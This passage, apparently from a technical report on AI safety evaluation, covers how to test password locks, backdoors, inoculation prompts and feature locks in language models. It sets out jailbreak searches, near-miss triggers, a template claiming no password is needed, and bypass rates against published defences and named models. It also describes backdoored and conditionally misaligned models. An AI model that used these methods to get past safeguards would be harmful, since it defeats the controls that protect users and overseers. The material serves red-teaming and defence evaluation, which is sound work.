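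The forecasts also assume that the test has reached the part of the distribution where the pattern holds. Suppose that one prompt in 50,000 uses a phrasing that opens the gate 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing that phrasing, in which case the ten highest scores won't reflect it. Among 100,000 prompts, the phrasing has an 86% chance of appearing at least once. A well-made password lock would cause the same kind of jump in the highest score. Changing the model can also lead to forecasting errors. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses extreme-value forecasts to train agents whose worst failures are easier to predict, and warns that safety training can lower every risk score without changing the shape of the tail, so that the forecast is still too low.

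The assumption most likely to fail is that the attacker keeps to one method. In a best-of-N attack, each attempt is a fresh random draw, and the attacker learns from a failure only that the request is probably hard. The chance that the next attempt succeeds therefore falls with each failure, as in the formula α/(α + β + N). An attacker who optimises uses failures to choose better prompts, so the chance of success can rise with every attempt. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their model, Biroli excludes them from his, and Jones and colleagues study only attackers who do not adapt.

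Hughes and colleagues' results show how much the attack method matters. When they sent successful text variations again, the same prompt worked only about 30% of the time, so the random search had mostly found lucky combinations of prompt and answer rather than prompts that work reliably. Adding a long prefix of examples in which an assistant complies changed the odds of success for every variation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked on 74% of requests after about 6,000 variations without the prefix, and reaching that rate with the prefix took only 274. The prefix without variations worked on only 6.3% of requests. Separate forecasts for the two methods would have missed most of the effect of combining them.

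These forecasts can work for some attacks that use optimisation. ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1 are trained through optimisation, but once trained they generate independent attempts, and SABER predicted their results about as well as those of random spelling changes. The number of attempts in such a forecast excludes the queries and computing power used to train the attacker, so an evaluator has to add these to the attack budget. If the attacker retrains on the target's responses, the old α no longer applies.

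These methods can therefore forecast leakage only for budgets stated as a number of attempts, with a fixed attack method and level of access. The tests support extrapolating about tenfold with SABER, a hundredfold with Biroli's model on two small models, and between tenfold and nearly a thousandfold with the Gumbel method, though with some very large errors. A forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion goes far beyond any of these tests. A budget in hours of skilled work, or one that includes [automated optimisation or fine-tuning], can't be converted into a number of random attempts. If attackers can use optimisation or fine-tuning, even a perfect best-of-N forecast gives only a lower bound on worst-case leakage.

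## Near-miss keys and reworded requests

Forecasts from repeated attempts assume that the attacker keeps writing prompts in the same way. An attacker can instead reword either the key or the request, and each needs its own test. Suppose a model writes exploits only when a password appears in its system prompt. Misspelling, translating or describing the password tests how exact the condition is. Leaving the password out and asking for the exploit in French, or as part of a code repair task, tests whether the model withholds exploits however they are requested or only refuses the requests used in training.

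A gate can withstand near-miss keys and still fail on reworded requests, or the reverse. SudoLM's test with thirty random keys covered neither. When a gate has no key, as with Fable 5's classifiers, testers can vary only the request. A reworded request led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026.

### Why training teaches a fuzzy condition

Ordinary software checks a password by comparing two strings, and one wrong character is enough to fail. Training installs no such comparison. It adjusts the weights until the model behaves correctly on the examples. Let q(k) be the probability that the model shows the withheld behaviour when the string k stands in the key's place. With a correct key k* and a set N of wrong strings, training in effect minimises

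$$
-\log q(k^*) - \sum_{k \in N} \log\big(1 - q(k)\big)
$$

If N contains only the empty string, a model that opens for every non-empty string has as low a loss as one that checks the key exactly. The loss has no term for wrong keys outside N, so the model's response to them depends on how it generalises. Similar strings often produce similar hidden states, so a misspelt key may get the same answer as the right one. Adding unrelated words to N as wrong keys raises the loss of a model that opens for any unusual word, but not of one that opens only for strings resembling the key.

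Research on *backdoors* shows the same looseness. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and later brings out with a trigger phrase, much as a password unlocks a withheld behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) found that partial or corrupted triggers still activate the behaviour at high rates, and lists this fuzziness as one of three signs of a planted backdoor. If the trigger is built on the word "DEPLOYMENT", its first five letters may be enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested triggers further from the original and found that different trigger words also brought out harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

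An attacker may be able to extract an approximate key from the model instead of guessing it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and used this to extract some of those examples. A password-locked model might leak fragments of its password in the same way, and a fragment could be enough to open a lock that accepts approximate keys.

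Low rates of accidental activation on ordinary queries are weak evidence of how a model responds to near misses, because people asking ordinary questions are not trying to come close to the trigger. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), 1.2% of 5,000 ordinary queries activated the backdoor in a Qwen model when the trigger was one word, and 0.1% did when it was a five-word combination. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting backdoors, sets a stricter standard, under which a trigger is specific only if nothing else activates the behaviour. No finite test can establish that, but a test with near misses comes closer than one with ordinary queries.

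### Wrong passwords as training examples

Developers sometimes have to train a model on answers that mix useful and harmful content, such as sports history with reckless safety advice. *Inoculation prompting* adds a system prompt to these examples that explicitly asks for the harmful trait. The model learns to associate the trait with the prompt, and the developer leaves the prompt out at deployment. The prompt is in effect a plain-English key that any user can type.

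Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tried to narrow this key by adding a clause to the inoculation prompt saying that the prompt applied only when the password "dziew" was present. In a typical training set of 5,000 examples, 3,750 paired the correct password with answers that showed the unwanted trait. Another 938 paired one of 24 wrong passwords with clean answers, and the remaining 312 had clean answers and no password.

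They trained each of six combinations of model and trait three times. They then tested the models using the inoculation prompt with nine wrong words that had not been used as wrong passwords in training, with three altered forms of the correct password (in brackets, in capitals and in full-width characters), and with no password. The table gives the average strength of the trait on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column gives the result of the formula for recovered capability, with the ordinary prompt as the floor and the correct password as the ceiling.

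| Trait | Ordinary prompt, no password | Strongest alternative to the password | Gap from there to the correct password | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 24.1 | 39.6 | 35.5 | 30% |
| Writing in capitals | 4.7 | 6.6 | 80.5 | 2% |
| Poetic style | 14.4 | 15.7 | 54.4 | 2% |
| Harmful financial advice | 20.8 | 23.7 | 67.7 | 4% |
| Dangerous sports advice | 23.5 | 30.2 | 58.1 | 10% |
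| Dangerous medical advice | 25.0 | 31.7 | 65.3 | 9% |

The lock leaked fairly little for every trait except sycophancy. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also trained control models on the same examples without the password clauses. In those models, the plain inoculation prompt raised sycophancy to 66.2, compared with 22.5 in the locked model when the password was missing. The control removes all the clauses at once, so it can't show how much of the narrowing came from the wrong passwords alone.

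Putting the correct password in brackets caused the sycophancy leak. The leak's 95% interval runs from 21.4 to 68.0, while the intervals for unrelated wrong words are about 9 to 12 points wide. Much of the extra width probably reflects differences between the three training runs, which would mean that the same recipe produced some models that leaked much more than others. The password also partly worked without the inoculation prompt, which the model should have required as well. With an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt, the password raised dangerous medical advice to 55.3.

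These figures may overstate how well the method works. Dymkiewicz and colleagues chose "dziew" from several candidates because it had the largest gap over the alternatives in a preliminary test, and a password chosen at random might do worse. They also didn't search for prompts that unlock the withheld behaviour.

### A key that users cannot type

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced the English prompt with a new token. They trained the token on about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the unwanted trait and one without, while keeping the rest of the model frozen. They then fine-tuned the model with the token as the entire system prompt for the harmful examples. Before deployment, they deleted the token's entries from the model's vocabulary. Users can't enter the key through the chat window because the tokeniser splits anything they type into the remaining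 tokens. Restoring the deleted entries brought the trait back, which confirms that the method withholds the trait rather than removing it.

They tested Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B with three separate measures:

- *Leakage* is the strength of the trait under prompts that do not ask for it. It corresponds to the locked floor, not to the leak rate.
- *Retention* is the share of answers that keep the useful trait, such as historical background.
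- *Trigger rate* measures how often the trait returns when a user types the English inoculation prompt, two paraphrases of it or two versions with one word changed.

On most tasks, the trigger rate measures how often the model gives misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions unrelated to the task. Training on narrow harmful examples can make a model misbehave far outside their topic, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. The table compares the trigger rates of the best English-prompt method and the new token.

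| Task | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous sports advice | 32.1 → 0.1 | 19.5 → 5.6 | 12.2 → 1.0 |
| Harmful financial advice | 32.3 → 0.4 | 26.5 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 0.2 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 22.4 → 6.5 | 14.9 → 7.6 | 3.2 → 0.7 |
| Gaming an evaluation metric | 14.7 → 1.6 | 7.5 → 3.4 | 4.0 → 0.0 |
| Hard-coding answers to software tests | 75.6 → 29.7 | 80.1 → 73.7 | 80.9 → 10.4 |
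| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 50.3 → 61.5 | not tested | 32.9 → 26.7 |
| Harassment (average score) | 25.4 → 50.0 | 24.8 → 54.2 | 26.4 → 40.6 |

On Qwen's sports task, the fall from 32% to 0.1% did not worsen the other two measures. Leakage fell from 0.137 to 0.119 on a scale of 0 to 1, and retention rose from 96% to 98.5%. On OLMo's financial task, however, retention fell from 47% to 27%.

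The method failed on the last two tasks for different reasons. On one, models often agreed with wrong answers without any prompting. Leakage on Qwen was 27%, compared with 18% for the English prompt, so the trait was not confined to the token. On the other, harassment, the English prompt directly instructs the model to be rude, and the original Qwen and OLMo models already follow that instruction. Making the key unreachable therefore does not stop someone from getting the behaviour by asking for it.

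A wider test used 21 typed prompts. Some replaced the key with look-alikes of the token, such as the letter z. Others varied the request, using the English prompt, translations, descriptions of the trait and malicious personas. On the sports and financial tasks, the danger score under the most effective prompt was at most 0.02 higher than the original model's score under the same prompt. On the medical task, it was between 0.12 and 0.27 higher.

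In a control experiment, a model responded to a typed letter in place of a key that nobody can type. Africa and Holmes repeated the procedure with a token made of random numbers, which they did not train on the pairs. On Qwen, typing the single letter z as the system prompt then raised the danger score by 0.27. They concluded that the untrained tokens worked largely because each was a system prompt one token long.

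They also built the password lock of Dymkiewicz and colleagues on their own three models, with the same password and a pool of 24 wrong ones. On these models, altered spellings and wrong passwords opened the lock, raising the danger score by 0.14 to 0.55 above the original model's. The bracketed password was the most effective variant on the sports task for Qwen and Gemma. Filtering out the password and normalising its spelling did not solve the problem. Near-spellings and letters replaced by digits still worked on Qwen, and almost any variant worked on Gemma. On OLMo, the clause worked even without a password in it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues had found the same trait fairly well locked in an older and smaller Qwen model, so an evaluator can't assume that a lock is secure because the same recipe worked on another model.

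A stronger search recovered part of the behaviour hidden by the new token. With access to the weights, Africa and Holmes used gradients (which show what changes to a prompt would help most) to write system prompts of 20 ordinary tokens. With these prompts, 71% of Gemma's sports answers and 53% of its financial answers gave believable dangerous advice. The figures were 42% and 25% on OLMo, and 4% and 6% on Qwen, close to its original level. Prompts written against a different Gemma model, inoculated in English, also reached 44% and 41%, so an attacker doesn't need the target's weights.

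The successful prompts were garbled requests for bad advice, and they did not put the model into the internal state that the missing token produces. A single combined score would not have shown that the attacker had bypassed the token rather than reproduced its effect. Deleting the trait was safer against this attack. A method that trains the harmful examples into a separate set of weights, then discards those weights, gave believable dangerous advice in at most 2.5% of answers. But it kept the useful trait in only 13% of Gemma's sports answers, compared with 89% for the new token.

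*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) applies a similar token to hazardous biology. Only the provider's software can insert it, and the locked Qwen2.5-14B refused 86.3% of hazardous questions without it. Refusals rose to 88.8% when a caller got the token itself into the question, and to 97.3% when the tokeniser split the typed characters into five ordinary pieces. In training, the token came directly before the answer, so the model probably learned its position too. Position hardly mattered in the backdoor result above, and because the two results differ, an evaluator should vary the key's position as well as its spelling.

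### Clean tests and hidden cues

A model can also acquire a gate that nobody designed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish recipes containing poison and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to eight standard questions about unrelated subjects, each asked 100 times. They then added a maritime theme to the same questions. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

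Zero leaks in 800 independent answers would give an upper bound of about 0.4% on the leak rate. That bound would hold for the standard questions, but the rate for the fishing trip would be more than 20 times the bound because the cue changes the distribution.

Diluting the harmful data with harmless data mostly hid the behaviour instead of preventing it. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22% for a mixture with 20% insecure code and 25% for one with 90%.

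Later training on harmless conversations worked better. After 10,000 such examples, the coding prompt produced misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, which was still about ten times the rate without the prompt. The remaining failures came mainly from two of the eight questions.

Inoculation prompts can themselves become cues for the withheld behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never identified themselves as Hitler. With the inoculation prompt, they did so almost every time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Prompts that forbade unexpected characters also brought the persona back at substantial rates, apparently because the models had associated it with the prompt's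 wording and form more than its meaning. A harmless prompt asking the model to be funny when role-playing had no effect in some training runs but brought the persona back up to 90% of the time in others.

Training the model on its own answers confined misalignment more closely to the exact prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers that it had generated under the inoculation prompt. Similar and opposite prompts then produced no misalignment, and the exact prompt produced a misalignment rate of 11.6%, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

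These experiments studied tendencies that arose as side effects of training, and many of the cued rates are low. A developer who deliberately trains a lock with thousands of contrasting examples might get a cleaner boundary. But the standard questions missed these behaviours because the questions shared no features with the harmful training data, and the same could happen with a deliberate lock. An evaluator who knows what the unlocked examples looked like should write test prompts with the same format, subject and phrasing.

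### When the condition is only an instruction

The gates above are in the weights. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, tested the simplest alternative, which is to put the gate in the system prompt. The prompt contains a secret, a password and an instruction to reveal the secret only to users who give the password. Their benchmark, PasswordEval, has 500 such scenarios written by GPT-4o, each with one request that includes the correct password and one with a wrong password or none. A program searches the response for the exact secret and the exact password, which avoids the errors of an AI judge but misses a paraphrased secret or a strong hint.

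They tried three attacks. The static one places every request in a fixed template, which states that no password is needed and that the conversation is fictional and educational. The two adaptive ones are GCG, the gradient search that Africa and Holmes used, and PAIR, the prompt-rewriting jailbreak that Glukhov and colleagues used as a comparison. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of requests without the password that obtained the secret or the password itself. The last column gives the percentage of plain requests with the correct password that obtained the secret.

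| Model | Plain request | Template | GCG | PAIR | Correct password |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3 3B | 12.4 | 63.8 | 14.4 | 23.8 | 36.8 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.6 | 49.4 | 15.2 | 8.0 | 58.4 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 36.6 | 77.6 | 53.4 | 70.0 | 95.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 14.2 | 88.2 | 16.4 | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 5.6 | 85.0 | 7.8 | 24.4 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 83.4 |
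| o4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 82.4 |
| o3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 90.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 20.4 | 87.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 | 59.6 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.4 | 95.4 |

These models are all old now, but the results are still useful. Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o both had perfect scores on plain requests, but their scores differed by 60 points under one fixed template. No attack was the strongest against every model.

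Sam and colleagues generated the GCG and PAIR prompts against LLaMA-3 8B and reused them on the other eleven models without adapting them. The results are therefore not evidence that adaptive attacks are weaker than static ones.

GPT-4o's zeros should also be read alongside the last column. Inside the template, its rate of releasing the secret to users with the correct password fell from 83.4% to 37.8%, so much of its resistance may come from refusing anything that resembles a jailbreak, whatever the password. o3's rate stayed at 90.2% inside the template and it leaked nothing, which is better evidence that it was applying the condition.

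A harder version requires between two and ten passwords, given one at a time in the right order. In conversations where the model should withhold the secret, only one password is wrong, often by a slight misspelling, so a model can't succeed by counting the turns. Most models withheld the secret less reliably as the number of passwords grew, although Gemini-2.5-Flash remained reliable. Each password also lengthens the conversation, so the decline could reflect difficulty with long conversations as much as with near misses.

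Letting the models reason before answering didn't consistently help, and it gave attackers another way to get the password. Gemini-2.5-Flash almost never revealed the password in its answers to plain requests, but the summaries of its reasoning often contained it, so an attacker who can read those summaries can copy the password into the next message. Sam and colleagues suggest having ordinary software check the password and perhaps keeping the secret out of the model's input. That removes the near-miss problem for a stored secret, but an ability in the model's weights can't be kept from the model this way.

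### A graded test

An evaluator can order near-miss keys by how much they differ from the correct key, and reworded requests by how much they differ from the original wording. The request stays fixed in the key test, and the key is absent in the request test.

| Distance | Key test | Request test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The exact key | The original request |
| Slight | Changed capitals, spacing, brackets or position | A paraphrase with the same structure |
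| Moderate | Missing, swapped or replaced characters | A translation or a change of tone |
| Large | A synonym, translation or description of the key | A new framing, such as fiction, teaching or repair |
| Very large | An unrelated word of the same kind | Cues from the unlocked training examples, or an instruction with the opposite meaning |

If the key is a phrase or a system prompt, the evaluator should also combine a slightly wrong key with a reworded request, since a model may treat each as partial evidence that the user is authorised.

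The test wordings have to differ from the training wordings in kind as well as in spelling. Dymkiewicz and colleagues held eight words out of training, but these were fragments and foreign words much like the 24 they trained on, and none opened the lock. The password in brackets, a different kind of variation, did open it. If the developer trained the gate on Spanish translations, new Spanish sentences are a weak test, and the evaluator should add languages that the training left out. Once the developer has used a set of wordings to repair the gate, she needs another set to test it.

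Two controls help to interpret the results. The first gives every reworded request to the same model with the gate open. If the unlocked model no longer performs the task, the rewording has spoiled the request, and a refusal from the locked model is not evidence that the gate works. The second gives the requests to the model as it was before it was trained to have the withheld behaviour. If that model responds in the same way, the wording elicits the behaviour without the hidden training, as with harassment. When the gate hides an ability that the original model already had, the second control instead gives another estimate of the unlocked ceiling.

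Subtracting a control's score can conceal a leak. On Gemma's sports task, none of the 21 typed prompts appeared to raise the new-token model's danger score above the original model's. But when Africa and Holmes later counted only advice that a novice might believe, a thrill-seeking coach persona put the new-token model 37 percentage points above the original. Under such prompts, the original model's bad advice may have been too absurd for anyone to follow, but it still earned a high danger score. The evaluator should therefore report the raw scores beside the difference and use a judge that identifies help an attacker could use.

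She should count wordings, not answers, as in any clustered sample. If she draws 60 wordings at random for one distance and sees no leaks in ten answers to each, she can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of wordings from that source would leak at least once in ten answers. There are eight such bounds, one for each of the four nonzero distances in each of the two tests. For all eight to hold at once with 95% confidence, she can allow each a 0.6% chance of error, which raises the limit from 5% to about 8%.

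The worst result in the table matters more than the average, but picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the worst case. With 13 equally effective prompts and independent errors of four points each, the highest score will on average be almost seven points too high. To address this in one of their tests, Africa and Holmes flagged every prompt that exceeded the original model's score by more than 0.02, then collected eight new answers to each request. A prompt that still works on the new answers is a real leak, and its success rate on them is a lower bound, within sampling error, on the worst-case leakage for any attacker who could have written it.

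## Automated search for inputs that open the gate

A graded test contains only the wordings that its designer thought of. A program can try far more, and it can use the target's responses to decide what to try next. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most attacks of this kind as a loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate prompts.
2. Send them to the target and score the responses.
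3. Select the candidates that came closest to a leak.
4. Update the source of candidates and start again.

As in multilevel splitting, the score has to distinguish better failed attempts from worse ones. It can come from token probabilities or a judge model that rates how much a response reveals. When every failed attempt returns the same block message, a simple version of the loop does no better than repeated sampling.

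### Families of search

*Gradient-guided search* uses a model's weights to calculate which token changes would most raise the probability of a chosen answer, then tries the most promising ones. The weights can belong to the target or to a similar model, since prompts that work on one model sometimes work on another. Nasr and colleagues consider these methods unreliable for language models, because a prompt can only change by whole tokens and small wording changes can have unpredictable effects.

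A second language model can also do the searching, as in PAIR, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt. TAP extends this to a tree of prompts, expanding the promising branches and dropping the rest. Reinforcement learning also updates the attacking model's weights, so it improves with training. *Evolutionary search* repeatedly alters a population of prompts and keeps the best-scoring ones. *Many-example prompts* place examples of an assistant complying with similar requests before the actual request. They use no feedback unless the attacker combines them with a search.

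Search budgets vary widely. Nasr and colleagues put the standard gradient search, GCG, at 500 steps of 512 queries each for a 20-token suffix. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran PAIR for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel streams. He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in *LOCKET*, used prompts with two, four and eight examples. The table's figure for evolutionary search is only an illustration.

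| Family | Access needed | Signal | Example of a budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient-guided | Weights of the target or a similar model | Predicted effect of each token change | 256,000 queries |
| Another language model | Chat | Text of the response and a judge's score | 96 prompts per request |
| Evolutionary | Chat | Ranking of candidates by score | 50 candidates for 200 generations, or 10,000 prompts |
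| Many-example prompts | Chat with room for a long input | None | One prompt per request |

An evaluator should record queries to the real service separately from computation done elsewhere, because only the queries are visible to the provider. A gradient search can run entirely on the attacker's own computers, so the provider sees only the finished prompt. A search through the chat window sends every failed attempt to the provider, who may close the account.

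### What makes an evaluation adaptive

PAIR adapts to the target's responses but ignores how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues argue that a convincing evaluation needs an attacker who knows the defence's design, adapts to it and has enough computing power to complete the attack. Developers had mostly tested their defences against fixed lists of old jailbreaks, or against an existing search algorithm with a small budget and no changes.

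Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose among gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, and an evolutionary search guided by a language model.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Instructions that emphasise the trusted text | Above 95% |
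| RPO | An optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training against attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training against attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A hidden test task | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
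| MELON | A hidden second run | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. MetaSecAlign had let through 2% of a standard set, and the two defences in the first row as little as 1%. Knowing how a defence works can raise the search's success rate further. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions again. The search's success rate against MELON was 76% without any information about this check and 95% once the attacking model knew how it worked.

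Ten of the 12 defences guard against *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page that the model reads on a user's behalf. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, try to stop users themselves from getting forbidden behaviour, as a gate must. In the tests of filters, the attacker also saw the filter's confidence score, which users of a commercial service normally can't see. The results are therefore better evidence about how to evaluate defences than about any particular gate. They show that a defence that stops nearly all old attacks can still fail almost completely against new ones.

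Nasr and colleagues set no limit on computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. An evaluator measuring worst-case leakage at a stated budget needs to know both. She can record how many queries each successful attack took and plot the share of tasks broken against the number of queries.

### LOCKET

He and colleagues designed LOCKET for companies that want to sell a chatbot's features, such as mathematics or database programming, one at a time. They set four requirements for a feature lock:

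- *Effectiveness:* the model refuses requests for locked features.
- *Utility:* the unlocked features work as well as they did without the lock.
- *Robustness:* adversarial prompts and shared credentials do not open the lock.
- *Scalability:* the lock supports many features and many customers without getting worse.

The base model supports every feature. Each feature has an adapter that makes the model refuse to provide it, and the server attaches the adapters for the features a customer has not bought. This avoids putting a password in the weights, where someone could extract it and pass it on, although customers could still share an account.

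The training aims to make the refusal survive disturbances inside the model. Let x be a request for the locked feature, c a fixed refusal and r the correct answer. Let δ be a list of numbers added to the model's hidden states. For any two responses a and b, define

$$
\ell(a, b; \delta) = -\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(b \mid x, \delta)\big)
$$

where π_θ is the probability that the model with the adapter gives a response. This loss is low when the model is likely to give a and unlikely to give b. Training alternates between two problems:

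$$
\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \ell(r, c; \delta), \qquad \min_\theta\ \ell(c, r; \delta^*)
$$

The left-hand problem is to find the disturbance of size at most ε that is most effective at making the model answer. The right-hand problem is to adjust the adapter so that the model refuses despite that disturbance. A separate term keeps the model's answers to ordinary conversation close to the base model's.

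The reasoning is that a jailbreak has to work by changing the hidden states, so a model that refuses under every change up to size ε should also resist prompts that nobody has written yet. In practice, "worst-case" means the worst change that 16 steps of gradient search found at the input and four of the hidden layers. A worse change may exist within the limit, and a real jailbreak may change the hidden states by more than ε.

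Locking several features at once caused a further problem. When He and colleagues added the adapters together, the refusals reinforced each other until the model answered "Sorry, sorry" to every prompt. They solved this by limiting the strength of the merged adapter in each layer. If ΔW is the merged change to the weights and ‖ΔW‖ is the most by which it can stretch any input, they apply

$$
\Delta W \leftarrow \Delta W \times \min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau \max_i \|\Delta W_i\|}{\|\Delta W\|}\right)
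$$

where ΔW_i is the change made by adapter i alone and τ is a setting between 0 and 1.

He and colleagues tested LOCKET on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on four features: mathematics, database queries, summarising and general knowledge. Whichever combination of features they locked, the locked ones scored zero on plain requests. Scores on the unlocked features fell by at most seven percentage points. The password locks they trained for comparison lowered those scores much more. Locking mathematics in the Llama model with a password cut its database score from 0.88 to 0.01 and its general knowledge score from 0.67 to 0.06. With LOCKET, the scores were 0.92 and 0.64.

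They then ran four attacks on 1,000 requests for each feature. AutoDAN-Turbo, the last in the table, is a language model that builds a collection of attack strategies as it runs. The ranges cover nine combinations of model and feature.

| Attack | Success against the password lock | Success against LOCKET |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many-example prompts | 12–92% | 0–2% |
| GCG | 25–87% | 1–3% |
| TAP | 55–94% | 2–3% |
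| AutoDAN-Turbo | 68–97% | 3–5% |

The difference is too large and too consistent to be noise. The middle column also shows that the attacks could succeed, so their failure against LOCKET is informative. But He and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the response contained no refusal words, such as "sorry" or "unable". This method counts wrong or meaningless answers as leaks and misses correct solutions that follow an apology. The mathematics questions had known answers, so they could have measured the recovered capability directly by marking the attacked model's solutions.

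The attacks were also weaker than they could have been. GCG ran for 125 steps with a batch size of 64, or about 8,000 candidates, which is 1/32 of the standard budget. None of the four attacks was adapted to models trained this way. All four targeted models with one locked feature, on the assumption that prompts that open a single lock also open a combination. But prompts that fail against a single lock may still open a combination, because limiting the merged adapter can leave each lock weaker than it was alone. With six features locked and no attack, a DeepSeek model still answered 12% of history questions correctly, compared with 54% when nothing was locked.

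### Is a local copy an upper bound?

He and colleagues assume that the attacker has a copy of the locked model on which to develop prompts, and say that this provides an upper bound for robustness. A copy certainly helps the attacker. Write C_copy for the class of attackers who have one, C_chat for those who only have the chat window, and S_A for the success rate of a particular attack A that uses the copy. For the same budget B,

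$$
W(C_{\text{chat}}, B) \le W(C_{\text{copy}}, B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad S_A \le W(C_{\text{copy}}, B)
$$

The measured 5% is an estimate of S_A. Both S_A and the worst-case leakage for chat users are at most W(C_copy, B), but either could be the larger of the two. The test gives the attacker more access than chat users have, but its search may miss inputs that a better search would find. The 5% can therefore serve as an upper bound for chat users only if no attacker with a copy could do better than AutoDAN-Turbo.

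In their comparison of earlier locks, He and colleagues credit the combination of a password lock and Circuit Breakers with resisting adaptive jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers without a password lock and broke it on every HarmBench request. This result doesn't prove that LOCKET would fail in the same way, but He and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may get past it. A report should therefore give the 5% as a lower bound for attackers who have a copy of the model.

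### Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 under automated attack

LOCKET's tests used small models. In June 2026, Franco ran a much larger set of searches against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The attacks came from an open model without safety training, which had access only to the text of the targets' responses. PAP rewords a request once, using human persuasion techniques. The fixed disguises include encodings, ciphers and role-play templates.

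| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TAP | 11.51% | 6.10% |
| PAIR | 7.98% | 4.30% |
| PAP | 3.67% | 0.54% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.18% | 0.04% |

The attacks that used feedback did far better than the disguises, even though Franco tried disguises nearly 47,000 times on each model. A test of familiar tricks would have found almost nothing. The PAIR figures are less comparable, because the run on Opus 4.8 covered 38 of the 55 subcategories and a fault stopped the run on Fable 5 after 27.

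Franco doesn't give the share of requests that at least one attack broke, but its range can be worked out from the number of confirmed leaks, which was 1,620 for Opus 4.8 and 702 for Fable 5. The share is at most 20.7% for Opus 4.8 and 9.0% for Fable 5, if no two attacks broke the same request. It is at least 11.5% and 6.1%, if TAP broke every request that the other attacks did.

These figures count only leaks that passed a second round of judging. A fast scorer guided each search and flagged apparent successes. A panel of three other models (Qwen3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT 5.5) then judged the flagged responses, and Franco counted a leak when at least two of them agreed. This removes many of the false alarms that a search collects by optimising against its own scorer, but it can't recover leaks that the scorer missed, because the panel judged only flagged responses. PAIR also stops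 searching on a request as soon as the scorer flags a success. If the panel then rejects that response, the request counts as unbroken, even though further searching might have found a real leak. Without human labels, the panel's own error rate is also unknown.

Most of the successes came in the first one or two rounds, and Franco concludes that further rounds would help the attacker little. The data support this only for short searches, because TAP ran for at most three rounds. Early successes are also to be expected when a list mixes easy and hard requests. A search that runs for thousands of rounds may find inputs that a three-round search can't.

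Cybersecurity is the most relevant category for conditional withholding because vetted customers are allowed help that the public is not. TAP broke Opus 4.8 on 83 cybersecurity requests and Fable 5 on three. Both models had their highest rates on child-safety requests, which nobody is supposed to get help with. The overall averages are therefore a poor measure of the gate around Fable's cybersecurity skills. The study also doesn't separate the effect of Fable's classifiers from that of its trained refusals, and it leaves out production safeguards such as monitoring.

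### What a failed search proves

A few rounds of TAP with one attacking model produced only three leaks among more than 700 cybersecurity requests. In the same month, Amazon's researchers got past the same model's safeguards. These results can both be correct, because worst-case leakage is defined over a class of attack strategies, and this use of TAP is only one of them.

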